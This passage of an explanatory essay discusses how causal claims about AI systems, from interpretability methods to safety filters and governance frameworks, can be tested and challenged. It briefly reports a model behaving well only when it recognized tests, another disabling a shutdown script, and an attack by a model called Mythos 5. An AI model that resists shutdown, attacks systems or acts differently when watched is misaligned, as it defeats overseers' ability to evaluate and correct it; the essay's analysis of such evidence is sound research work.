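Joshi and colleagues describe counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too strong for claims about an exact edit to a saved prompt, because a researcher can run the model on the edited prompt. It is fair for claims about concepts, such as "the model would have refused if it had recognized the request as harmful." To test that claim, a researcher first has to decide which edits count as recognizing harm, and different choices may give different answers.

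### Claims that go beyond the evidence

Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. Readers could take about half of the claims to assert more than the method supports. This count depends on treating verbs such as "encodes" as causal. Some researchers may use these verbs only by convention, so the count is a better measure of ambiguous language than of mistakes.

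The cases Joshi and colleagues collect from other research are more worrying, because in each one a method that worked in one test failed in another. In work by Tan and others, a probe predicted a concept accurately, but steering along the same direction did not reliably change the model's behavior. This can happen if the probe detects a copy of the information that later layers never use, since the probe's accuracy doesn't depend on whether they use it.

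Miller and others studied circuits, the subsets of a network's components that researchers think produce a behavior. Ablating a circuit could suppress a behavior on the test prompts, but the circuit proved brittle when the inputs changed. Under the first rule in the table above, for example, this could happen if the test prompts activate only A. Ablating A would stop every refusal on those prompts, but a new prompt that activates B would still produce one.

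The third case concerns sparse autoencoders, which researchers train to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a long list. A language model then describes the kind of text on which each feature is active, and the description is scored on how well it predicts the feature's activity on new text. Heap and others found that such descriptions can score well even on random structure, since even a random function of a text will respond to some recognizable patterns in it. A high score is therefore evidence that the description matches the feature's activity, but not that the model uses the feature for anything.

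Sparse autoencoders also have an identification problem. Their training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features, and quite different sets of features can do about equally well. For example, if sentiment and topic always change together in the training data, researchers can't use that data to separate a feature for one from a feature for the other. Joshi and colleagues propose collecting pairs of texts that differ in more varied ways, which provably separates the two under certain assumptions. Researchers then have to check that the pairs contain this variation, which is easier than checking what a feature means.

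### Testing whether a network follows an algorithm

Some researchers want to explain a whole computation instead of a single component. Under causal abstraction, a simple high-level algorithm describes a network if interventions on the algorithm's variables have the same effects as matching interventions on the network's activations.

Researchers test this with interchange interventions, a form of activation patching in which the algorithm predicts the result. One standard task, which Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, use in their experiments, gives a network four items. The right answer is "yes" if both the first pair and the second pair match, or if neither does. A natural algorithm checks the first pair, checks the second pair and compares the two results. The test goes as follows:

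1. Take a base input such as (a, a, b, c). Only the first pair matches, so the answer is "no."
2. Take a source input such as (d, e, f, f), in which the first pair doesn't match.
3. In the algorithm, keep the base input but replace the result for the first pair with the one from the source. Now neither pair matches, so the algorithm's answer becomes "yes."
4. In the network, run the source input and save the activations that supposedly hold the result for the first pair. Run the base input with those activations in place of its own, and see whether the network also answers "yes."

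Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network gives the algorithm's answer. A score of 100% means the algorithm correctly predicted the results of many experiments that could have gone otherwise. This looks like strong evidence, but other algorithms, or the same algorithm in other parts of the network, may also score 100%.

### Counting the explanations that pass

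In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) measured this difficulty in networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Many algorithms can do this. One checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, and outputs 1 if at least one is but not both. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and outputs 1 if either is true.

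The researchers looked for explanations in two ways. They first started from the network, running every possible circuit with the other components removed and keeping those that always gave the right answer. For each circuit they kept, they looked for logic gates, such as AND and OR, that matched the activity of each neuron. They found 85 circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. They then started from two candidate algorithms and searched for mappings from each algorithm to groups of neurons that passed every interchange intervention. They found 159 mappings, including some for each algorithm.

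As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping of an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. The circuit counts are too low because they exclude circuits that contained most of the network.

Some of these explanations may differ only in a connection that hardly matters, so the totals probably overstate how much they differ in practice. Méloux and colleagues report that, in their experiments, looking for the simplest explanation did not narrow the options to one. They also doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject one algorithm in favor of a completely different one.

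It is unclear how far the problem extends to language models. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to about four, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Large language models perform many more tasks than that, so the problem might be smaller in them. But a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few small layers alone. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, each of these 3,209 could complete it. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that they studied toy tasks, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale should show why.

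For each of the 159 mappings, swapping the mapped activations changes the output as the algorithm predicts, so the claim about that intervention's effect is true. An engineer who only wants to control the output can use any of them. But they can't all be *the* way the network computes XOR, and a researcher who stopped after finding the first would have had no sign that the others existed.

### A mapping that can fit any algorithm

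The search in small networks was for variables in groups of neurons. Many researchers think that networks spread a variable over many neurons, so they first convert a layer's activations to new coordinates and make the swap there. The function that converts the activations, φ, is called an alignment map. It must be reversible so that the experimenter can return to ordinary activations after the swap and let the network continue.

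The definition of causal abstraction allows φ to leave the neurons as they are, to transform them linearly (in effect, a rotation), or to be a reversible neural network of its own. The linear option suits the common hypothesis that networks store concepts as directions.

Sutter and colleagues prove that if any reversible map is allowed, every algorithm for a task fits every network that performs the task. The theorem also requires the set of possible inputs to be countable, as the set of texts is. Each layer must retain all the information in the input and be able to lead to any output, given suitable activations. The network must also have enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.

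Roughly, the reason is that a layer still contains the whole input, so φ can recover the input and write the value of the algorithm's variable into one coordinate, while the others keep a record of the input. After a swap that changes this value, the coordinates contain a combination that no real input produces. The network's normal behavior doesn't constrain how φ maps such a combination, so φ can map it to activations that lead to whatever answer the algorithm requires. The swap then succeeds, but because the map has computed the algorithm, not because the network does. An unrestricted map therefore guarantees that the prediction comes true, as Sofia's rule for what counts as an intervention did.

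The experiments show that such maps can be found in practice. On the task with four items, linear maps found both pairs' results in the early layers of a trained network but did much worse in the third layer. Non-linear maps did almost perfectly in every layer, so any conclusion that the network had finished with those variables by the third layer would depend on the choice of map. With the most complex map, accuracy exceeded 80% even for a network with random weights, where guessing would give roughly 50%.

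Sutter and colleagues then tested language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. A typical prompt introduces Juana and Kristi and ends "Kristi gave it to," and the model should continue with "Juana." The proposed algorithm determines which of two orders the names follow and picks a name accordingly. Only the models with 160 million parameters or more learned the task, but a non-linear map made the algorithm fit models of every size. The fit was perfect for untrained models. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but the most complex map gave near-perfect results at every stage of training.

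An untrained model can't be following an algorithm for a task it can't do, so a perfect score is not enough to show that a model follows one. The accuracy of linear maps, by contrast, roughly followed the model's own ability and came close to perfect only at the end of training. Sutter and colleagues can't formally justify concluding that the model stores the relevant variable linearly, though they find that conclusion tempting. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task itself, which suggests that even they can learn part of the answer.

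The non-linear maps had low accuracy on a harder test, in which none of the names in the prompts had been used to fit the maps. Earlier tests had also used new prompts, but with names from the fitting data. Testing on held-out data is therefore useful only if the data differs from the training data in something that the map could have memorized. Passing the harder test would not prove that an explanation is unique, but the test would rule out many bad explanations.

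Sutter and colleagues advise researchers to use only linear maps if they have reason to think the features they are looking for are linear. Otherwise, researchers have to trade accuracy against complexity, and there is no agreed way to do so. The restriction to linear maps is an a priori assumption, like leaving an arrow out of a causal graph, and a good score under it is evidence about the network only to the extent that researchers can defend the assumption.

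### Is it enough that a method works?

One reply is that none of this matters if the method works. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains why Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. The team now judges methods by proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks that stand in for a real goal in AI safety.

Their leading example is a test of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had shown no misaligned behavior in Anthropic's existing tests, apparently because it recognized them as tests. When researchers at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being evaluated, the rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8%. The researchers could learn that the original 0% was misleading without a full account of how the model works.

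This is also the kind of experiment missing from the replay of Mythos 5's attack, since it changes what the model assumes without changing the text. But 8% is the rate under a particular edit, and the rate in real use may differ. The figure could be too low because the edit only partly solved the problem of awareness, or too high if the vector also weakened something else, such as general caution. Comparing the vector with others of the same size would show whether any disturbance of the activations has a similar effect.

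Nanda and colleagues also recommend trying simple methods first. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down, they read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about whether to finish its task or allow the shutdown. When they clarified in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied. This shows that a clear instruction is enough to prevent the behavior in that setting. It is weaker evidence that confusion was the cause, because a model that resisted shutdown in order to finish its task might also obey a firmer instruction, much as Mythos 5 mostly stopped attacking when told not to.

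The team's own experience with sparse autoencoders is a good argument for proxy tasks. The team spent much of 2024 working on the autoencoders, partly to make them reconstruct activations more accurately, and found it hard to say what the improvements meant. It learned more from testing a concrete prediction, that probes built on the autoencoders' features would carry over better to new kinds of data. The prediction was mostly false, and the team made sparse autoencoder research a lower priority.

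Joshi and colleagues instead argue from the same kind of result that success on a proxy task supports a wider claim only if it rules out other explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. On this view, the probes failed on new data because the training data had not determined which features should carry over. Nanda and colleagues recognize the danger and give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now," which could do very well on a benchmark but miss real strategic deception. They propose continuing to look for ways a method could succeed on the proxy but fail on the goal. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of their post, objects that they don't explain who should do this, when or how.

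Both sides are partly right. A developer who has tested a steering vector can justify using it on the same system and prompts without knowing whether it corresponds to a concept. To rely on it for a new model or a new kind of attack, they need a reason to expect the same result, and past success is a poor reason if it is consistent with many different explanations. Joshi and colleagues say that identification theory makes such failures predictable, but they explain the probes' failure after the fact. For large models, weak assumptions are often easier to find by testing than by proof, and the test with new names found one this way.

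### Where practice is going

Anthropic has moved in the same direction as Google DeepMind. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Jack Lindsey reports that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This is evidence of what a leading laboratory finds useful under time pressure, but it doesn't settle whether complete explanations are possible.

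Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, are pursuing the opposite approach. Cammarata's working hypothesis in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* is that a network's own neurons are its natural building blocks, so researchers can study them directly instead of first training an autoencoder to untangle them. A companion study by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, finds that neurons are sparse, easy to describe briefly and predictable. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that, in this study, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%.

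If Goodfire is right, researchers would have a reason to work with neurons as they are, and less reason to use the most flexible alignment maps. That would remove one source of ambiguity, but explanations still would not be unique, because the thousands that Méloux and colleagues found were already built from ordinary neurons. A short description that predicts when a neuron fires is also only evidence of association, and only an edit can show how the neuron affects the output.

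One of Lindsey's reasons for the change at Anthropic is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss what matters. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models. Lindsey writes that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring techniques that inspect a model's activations directly. Anthropic has also trained Claude to translate its own internal activity into readable text. Like a probe, even an accurate translation can show that a model had a thought when it acted, but not that the model would have acted differently without that thought.

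Lindsey's other main reason is the growing number of incidents to investigate, including the attack by Mythos 5. Investigators often need to know what the model was "thinking" and which parts of the situation led it to act. They can test some answers to these counterfactual questions by rerunning the model on an edited copy of the saved transcript, but only if they have access to the model's weights.

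## How outsiders challenge a causal model

Most people with a stake in a causal claim about an AI system, such as regulators, customers and rival researchers, can't rerun the system or read its logs. They usually have only what the developer published. If the developer published only a result, a critic can say little more than that correlation is not causation. If the developer also published a causal graph, the critic can dispute a particular arrow and work out how much the result would change if that arrow were wrong.

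### Five kinds of challenge

A variable may measure the wrong thing. Court records, for example, show whom the police arrested, not who broke the law. A developer can answer this objection by checking a sample of cases against a better measure, mainly to see whether the errors depend on the intervention. If a classifier misses a fifth of harmful outputs both before and after the intervention, and raises no false alarms, it measures a true fall of 10 per 10,000 as a fall of 8, which understates the effect. But if the intervention makes harmful outputs harder to detect, the measured rate can fall even when the true rate does not.

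An arrow in the causal model may be missing or reversed. In the dispute over the session table, checking when someone set the hardness flag could settle the arrow's direction. Other cases may need a test of an implied independence, or an experiment. The critic should also explain what difference the arrow makes, because many arrows make no difference. For instance, review may well tire the reviewers, but adding an arrow from review to tiredness doesn't change the total effect of review on success.

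The easiest objection is that the graph leaves out a common cause, since some variables always go unrecorded. The objection is more convincing when the critic names a candidate variable and gives a reason to think its effects are strong. The developer can then measure that variable, or calculate how strong its effects would have to be to change the conclusion.

An outsider can question whether the action taken is the intervention represented in the model. According to *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), an AI agent's action counts as do(X = x) if the agent sets X independently of X's usual causes and of noise. An agent that restarts a server only when the server looks unhealthy fails this condition, so the effect of restarting can't be read directly from its logs. The paper's own example of an action that fails is rephrasing a prompt to the language model whose reasoning is in question.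 Records of what triggered each action are the best evidence of whether it meets the condition.

Finally, the result may not hold where someone wants to use it. If the first graph of the review sessions is right, review adds 10 points to success in hard sessions and 5 in easy ones. A company whose sessions are 90% easy should expect (0.1 × 10) + (0.9 × 5) = 5.5 points instead of 7.5. This calculation assumes that the share of hard sessions is the only relevant difference between the two companies, which the critic can also dispute.

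### An exchange over a safety filter

Developers will soon have to defend such claims in public. OpenAI has promised a report in early 2027 covering how well its safeguards worked in the second half of 2026 (Sina, *OpenAI将于2027年初发布首份安全报告*, 2026). The following exchange is invented.

A company adds a filter that blocks some of its chatbot's answers before users see them, and switches it on in half of its regions. In those regions, an automated classifier flags 40 of every 10,000 conversations as harmful in the month before the change and 20 in the month after. The company announces that the filter halved harmful outputs.

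It also publishes its estimand and graph. The estimand is the difference in the share of conversations with a harmful answer if the filter were on for everyone or off for everyone. The graph has these arrows:

users' requests → harmful answers

filter → harmful answers → flagged conversations

The two most important assumptions behind the missing arrows are that the filter and harmful answers have no common cause and that the filter affects the number of flags only by reducing harm.

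A critic points out that the company released a new version of the chatbot in the same week. If the new version gives fewer harmful answers, the release schedule is a common cause that the graph omits. The company can check this because it released the new version in all of its regions and the filter in only half of them. In the regions without the filter, flagged conversations fell from 40 to 28. The new version therefore seems to account for 12 of the drop of 20 in the regions with the filter, and the filter for the other 8. This estimate assumes that flagged conversations would have fallen equally in both halves without the filter. Their equal starting rates make that more plausible but don't prove it.

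The critic's second objection is that the flags may not measure harm accurately. The filter uses a classifier much like the one that counts the flags, and users may rephrase a blocked request until they get a harmful answer that neither classifier recognizes. That would add a direct arrow from the filter to the flags, bypassing harm. The company responds by having people read 100,000 random conversations from each half of its regions, without telling them which half each came from. The readers find harmful answers in 35 per 10,000 conversations without the filter and 31 per 10,000 with it.

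| Comparison | Without filter | With filter | Estimated effect per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before and after, by classifier | 40 | 20 | -20 |
| Regions in the same month, by classifier | 28 | 20 | -8 |
| Regions in the same month, by human readers | 35 | 31 | -4 |

If all the classifier's flags were correct, it missed 7 of 35 harmful conversations without the filter and 11 of 31 with it. The critic's explanation predicts a higher miss rate with the filter, although chance could also produce a gap of that size.

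The company no longer claims that the filter halved harmful outputs, but the two sides still disagree. The 95% interval for the last estimate runs from a fall of 9 to a rise of 1. The company points out that this includes its estimate of a fall of 8, and the critic that it includes zero. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall of 4, the readers would need about 320,000 conversations from each half. Randomly assigning the filter to accounts would remove doubt about whether the regions are comparable. Neither more conversations nor random assignment would settle whether a violent scene in a short story counts as harmful, which is partly a question of values.

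The critic could have raised both objections without a graph. But the company had published one with two arrows missing, so it couldn't deny assuming that those two direct effects didn't exist.

### Loftus's case for stating more

Loftus argues that this exposure to criticism is usually good for science. Suppose an experiment changes X and Y stays the same. The result refutes a causal model in which X affects Y, if everyone agreed beforehand on what counted as changing X. It doesn't refute a model that only predicts Y from X, and other researchers may keep using that model as if X were worth changing.

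Loftus thinks this gives authors a reason to avoid causal models, because reviewers can attack each assumption they add and later research can refute each conclusion. Yet authors often want readers to act on their results. He cites a review of observational studies published in four leading medical journals in 2010, in which 56% of the studies recommended a medical practice. Only 14% of those called for a randomized trial to confirm the result. Authors can also write that X "drives" or "is linked to" Y and leave readers to draw the causal conclusion, although readers usually know less than the authors about the study's limits.

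Loftus proposes holding causal and predictive models to the same standard. Reviewers should ask whether a predictive study has only predictive goals, and researchers who state no causal assumptions shouldn't hint at causal conclusions. This seems right whatever the researchers' motives. Loftus also suspects that a preference for predictive models is often a way of avoiding responsibility, but he says he has no evidence to cite for this.

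Criticism should also focus on the parts of a model that matter for its intended use. Loftus gives the example of a self-driving car whose software relies on classical mechanics. The theory is false, but that doesn't matter unless the car approaches the speed of light. Likewise, if the parties to a discrimination dispute disagree about only one path in a graph, they gain little from testing the rest.

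People may disagree about which parts of a causal model matter. A company deciding whether to keep its filter may care only about the total number of harmful answers, while a parent may care about the ones that reach children. The filter could reduce the total without reducing the number that reach children. A developer who dismisses an objection as irrelevant therefore has to say which decision the model is for.

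### The social science inside the graph

In *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML*, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman describes a talk by the machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton. Lipton objected that causal methods are conceptually elegant but need assumptions that researchers can't really support in machine learning problems, which involve many variables and observational data. Researchers who use these methods are therefore often left with a very hard question about society.

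Hullman illustrates the problem with an example from the philosopher Lily Hu. Jamal, a Black student with a 3.7 grade average at Pomona High School, doesn't get a callback from an employer. To judge whether this was fair, an auditor might ask what would have happened to his white counterpart, Greg. Greg could be a student at the same school with the same grades, a student there with a 3.9 (adjusted for the school's average racial gap in grades), or a student at nearby Diamond Ranch High School with a 3.82 (adjusted for the national gap). To choose among them, the auditor needs to know how race affects schooling and grades, and which of those effects an employer may fairly take into account. There is also a separate dispute over whether race can be a cause at all.

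One reply is that the auditor has to make this choice with or without a graph. Anyone who compares Jamal with a white student with the same grades at the same school has picked the first Greg, perhaps without noticing. Specific assumptions are also easier to check. For example, Hu described Pomona as predominantly Black and Diamond Ranch as predominantly white, but a reader of Hullman's post looked up the figures and found that Pomona was 7% Black and Diamond Ranch 4% white. Hu's philosophical point doesn't depend on the schools' demographics, but the results of an audit that used them would.

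The reply answers only half of the objection, because critics may now know which fact is missing but may have no way to learn it. In that case, the auditor should report the results for each causal graph instead of choosing the most convenient one.

### Neat graphs and unsupported guesses

A published graph may also make guesses look like findings. The best evidence comes from medicine, where causal graphs are more common. Deng and Du (2026), in *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals*, examined 72 graphs from 66 studies in four such journals. For 50 of the graphs, the original researchers didn't say what evidence supported the arrows. They cited published evidence for only 11. In 39 cases, they adjusted for different variables from those the graph called for, sometimes because data were missing and sometimes because they had added variables that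 weren't confounders.

Many of these graphs therefore did not guide the analysis, though readers would assume they did. Deng and Du did not check whether the mismatches changed any results, so the practical harm is unknown. They could find the mismatches only because the graphs were public. An earlier review by Tennant, Murray and colleagues (2021), *Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders in applied health research*, covered 234 articles that reported using causal graphs. Only 62% made a graph available, and 21% stated the estimand. The graphs averaged 12 variables and 29 arrows. Twelve variables allow up to 66 arrows, so a graph of that size omits 37. Each omission is an assumption that one variable has no direct effect on another, and any of these assumptions may need defending.

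Both reviews studied what authors published, not how readers responded. Evidence is lacking on whether a graph makes people trust a claim more than they should, or whether critics find more errors with a graph than with a written list of assumptions. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) raises the concern that explanations of a model's predictions might mislead users into thinking they have causal insight. The same concern is reasonable for graphs, but it is still a conjecture.

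Graphs may also exclude people who can't read them, even though those people often know things the analyst doesn't. A content moderator, for example, is more likely than a statistician to know that blocked users rephrase their requests. Developers can reduce the problem by writing each important assumption as a sentence, such as "users whose requests are blocked give up," which a moderator can dispute without knowing what a missing arrow means.

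People can also help to build a graph without drawing it. In *Relationships to land as a determinant of wellness* (2022), a study of Indigenous women and gender-diverse people in Toronto, one researcher designed the graph using published work, her own experience as an urban Indigenous woman and birthworker, and conversations with community partners. Because the partners' knowledge reached the graph through her, readers would need to know whether the partners agreed with the result.

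### Discrimination cases and political disputes

Courts already ask causal questions about discrimination, but outsiders often can't inspect the system that made a decision. Binkyte and colleagues report that in *Loomis*, a US case about the COMPAS risk score, the court relied on experts' general assessments of the tool because nobody could trace how it had reached the disputed score.

One proposed audit needs no access to the algorithm's internal logic. The auditor asks the usual question of whether the outcome would have been different but for a protected characteristic, and also whether it would have been different but for the algorithm. To answer the second question, the auditor estimates the total effect of the characteristic on past human decisions and compares it with the total effect on the algorithm's decisions. If the two effects match, the disparity may come from the organization's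 long-standing practices. If the algorithm widens the disparity or introduces a new one, its design may need scrutiny. If the algorithm reverses the disparity, a court could see the change either as a correction or as hiding real social conditions.

In a simulated hiring example, being liberal raised a candidate's chance of being hired by 2.7 percentage points when people made the decision. When an algorithm that relied mainly on home address decided, being liberal lowered the chance by 8.4 points. With a predictor that the researchers label "fair", it raised the chance by 8.1 points, which their scheme classifies as amplifying the disparity. A court can therefore use the comparison to see what changed, but not to decide which result is just. The auditor also needs a causal model of how the characteristic affects applicants, and the opposing side can challenge that model in any of the ways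 described above. The method is still a proposal, and its designers have illustrated it only with simulated data.

Some evidence suggests that political disagreements can depend on causal ones. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research by Barbara Kiviat on whether insurers should use credit scores to set prices. Policymakers with different moral views of the practice also held different beliefs about which unrecorded causes link credit to insurance claims. For instance, someone who thinks that carelessness causes both low scores and claims may find the practice fair, while someone who thinks that low scores mostly reflect bad luck may not. The paper suggests that causal graphs could make such disagreements explicit in future deliberation, but it does not report that the policymakers used them.

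*A Systems Thinking Approach to Algorithmic Fairness* (Lam, 2025) proposes drawing separate graphs for the political left and right. In Lam's account, people on the left tend to attribute group disparities to unjust circumstances, so they see the data as biased and favor policies such as affirmative action. People on the right tend to attribute the disparities to individual choices, so they trust the data more and prefer decisions that ignore group membership. The graphs could show which facts would matter to each side. They would be less useful to the many people who think both explanations are partly true, because those people disagree about how large each effect is, which arrows alone don't show.

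### AI governance and safety assurance

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a stated causal path in risk assessments. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely only if it meets five criteria. One is that someone can identify a causal pathway by which the capability could lead to severe harm, such as thousands of deaths. Another makes an explicit comparison, requiring that the same harm not be possible with existing tools and without frontier AI. OpenAI describes the pathways in words, without a graph or a list of missing arrows.

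In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI used this framework to designate Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, which requires stronger safeguards. But tests of what a model can do provide evidence only about the start of a causal pathway. They don't measure how often attackers would complete it or how well the safeguards would stop them. The criteria may also change, since OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

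OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, comes closer to inviting a challenge because it commits the company to documenting why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might fail. Outsiders can use those conditions to challenge the justification only if they can see them. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, arguing that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described as an aspiration full safety cases, which are comprehensive, evidence-based arguments about risk.

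In *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance*, Paz (2025) proposes a framework in which regulators would set out the causal path to each harm and the evidence that would distinguish rival accounts of it. Paz developed the approach in research on why engineering students drop out. He warns that companies adapt to rules, for example by splitting up a system to stay below a regulatory threshold. A causal path that was accurate when a regulator wrote it down may therefore be out of date once the rule takes effect.

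Research on autonomous vehicles and robots has produced more formal proposals. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) builds a framework for safety arguments around a causal model and four categories of evidence. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) argues that engineers need to know how worsening visibility or a degraded sensor affects safety, not only that collisions are more common in poor visibility. *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2026) proposes machine-checkable causal models of the conditions under which a system can operate safely, and illustrates them with driving examples.

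*Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) adds a check during operation. If current evidence no longer supports an assumption behind the safety argument, the system should gather more information, hand over the decision or refrain from acting. The system would then routinely test whether a result carries over. However, the check would cover only the assumptions that engineers had thought to write down, and they often leave out the assumption represented by a missing arrow in the causal diagram.

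### What a report should disclose

Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that researchers who study the internal workings of AI models rarely publish enough for this kind of challenge. None of the ten papers they examined had a section stating the assumptions behind its causal claims, and five treated a performance score as causal support without distinguishing the two. They also found no such section in a further 30 papers, but this evidence is much weaker because the coders saw only abstracts and basic details, which would rarely reveal one.

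Lin and Liu want authors to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal and how they identify the effect. The main text should then list the assumptions, give reasons for each, and explain what would count against it and how the conclusions would change if it were false. Authors might meet these requirements with boilerplate, as the medical graphs with unexplained arrows suggest. Lin and Liu reply that reviewers should be told to look for substance, but this will work only if reviewers have the time and knowledge to do so.

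*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) is a good example of a substantive disclosure. The researchers planted a misleading cue in a model's prompt and tested whether the model's explanation of its answer depended on the cue. Three methods found no evidence of dependence that held up against the controls. The paper concludes only that these edits, at these places and strengths, did not reveal a dependence, which leaves open whether one exists.

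A report that others can test should include:

1. The action, the comparison and the cases, with the date on which the team fixed them.
2. The estimand, in a sentence that a non-specialist can follow.
3. The causal graph, with a reason for each arrow and for each missing arrow that affects the answer.
4. How the team measured each variable, and whether the intervention could have changed the measurement errors.
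5. The assumptions that identify the effect, including those that no available data can test.
6. For each main assumption, a test and the size of violation it could detect, a sensitivity analysis, or a description of the finding that would count against it.
7. Every difference between the analysis that the graph called for and the one the team carried out.
8. The data, or tables detailed enough for a critic to recalculate the estimate under another graph.
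9. The systems, users and period to which the result should apply, and the changes that would require a new test.
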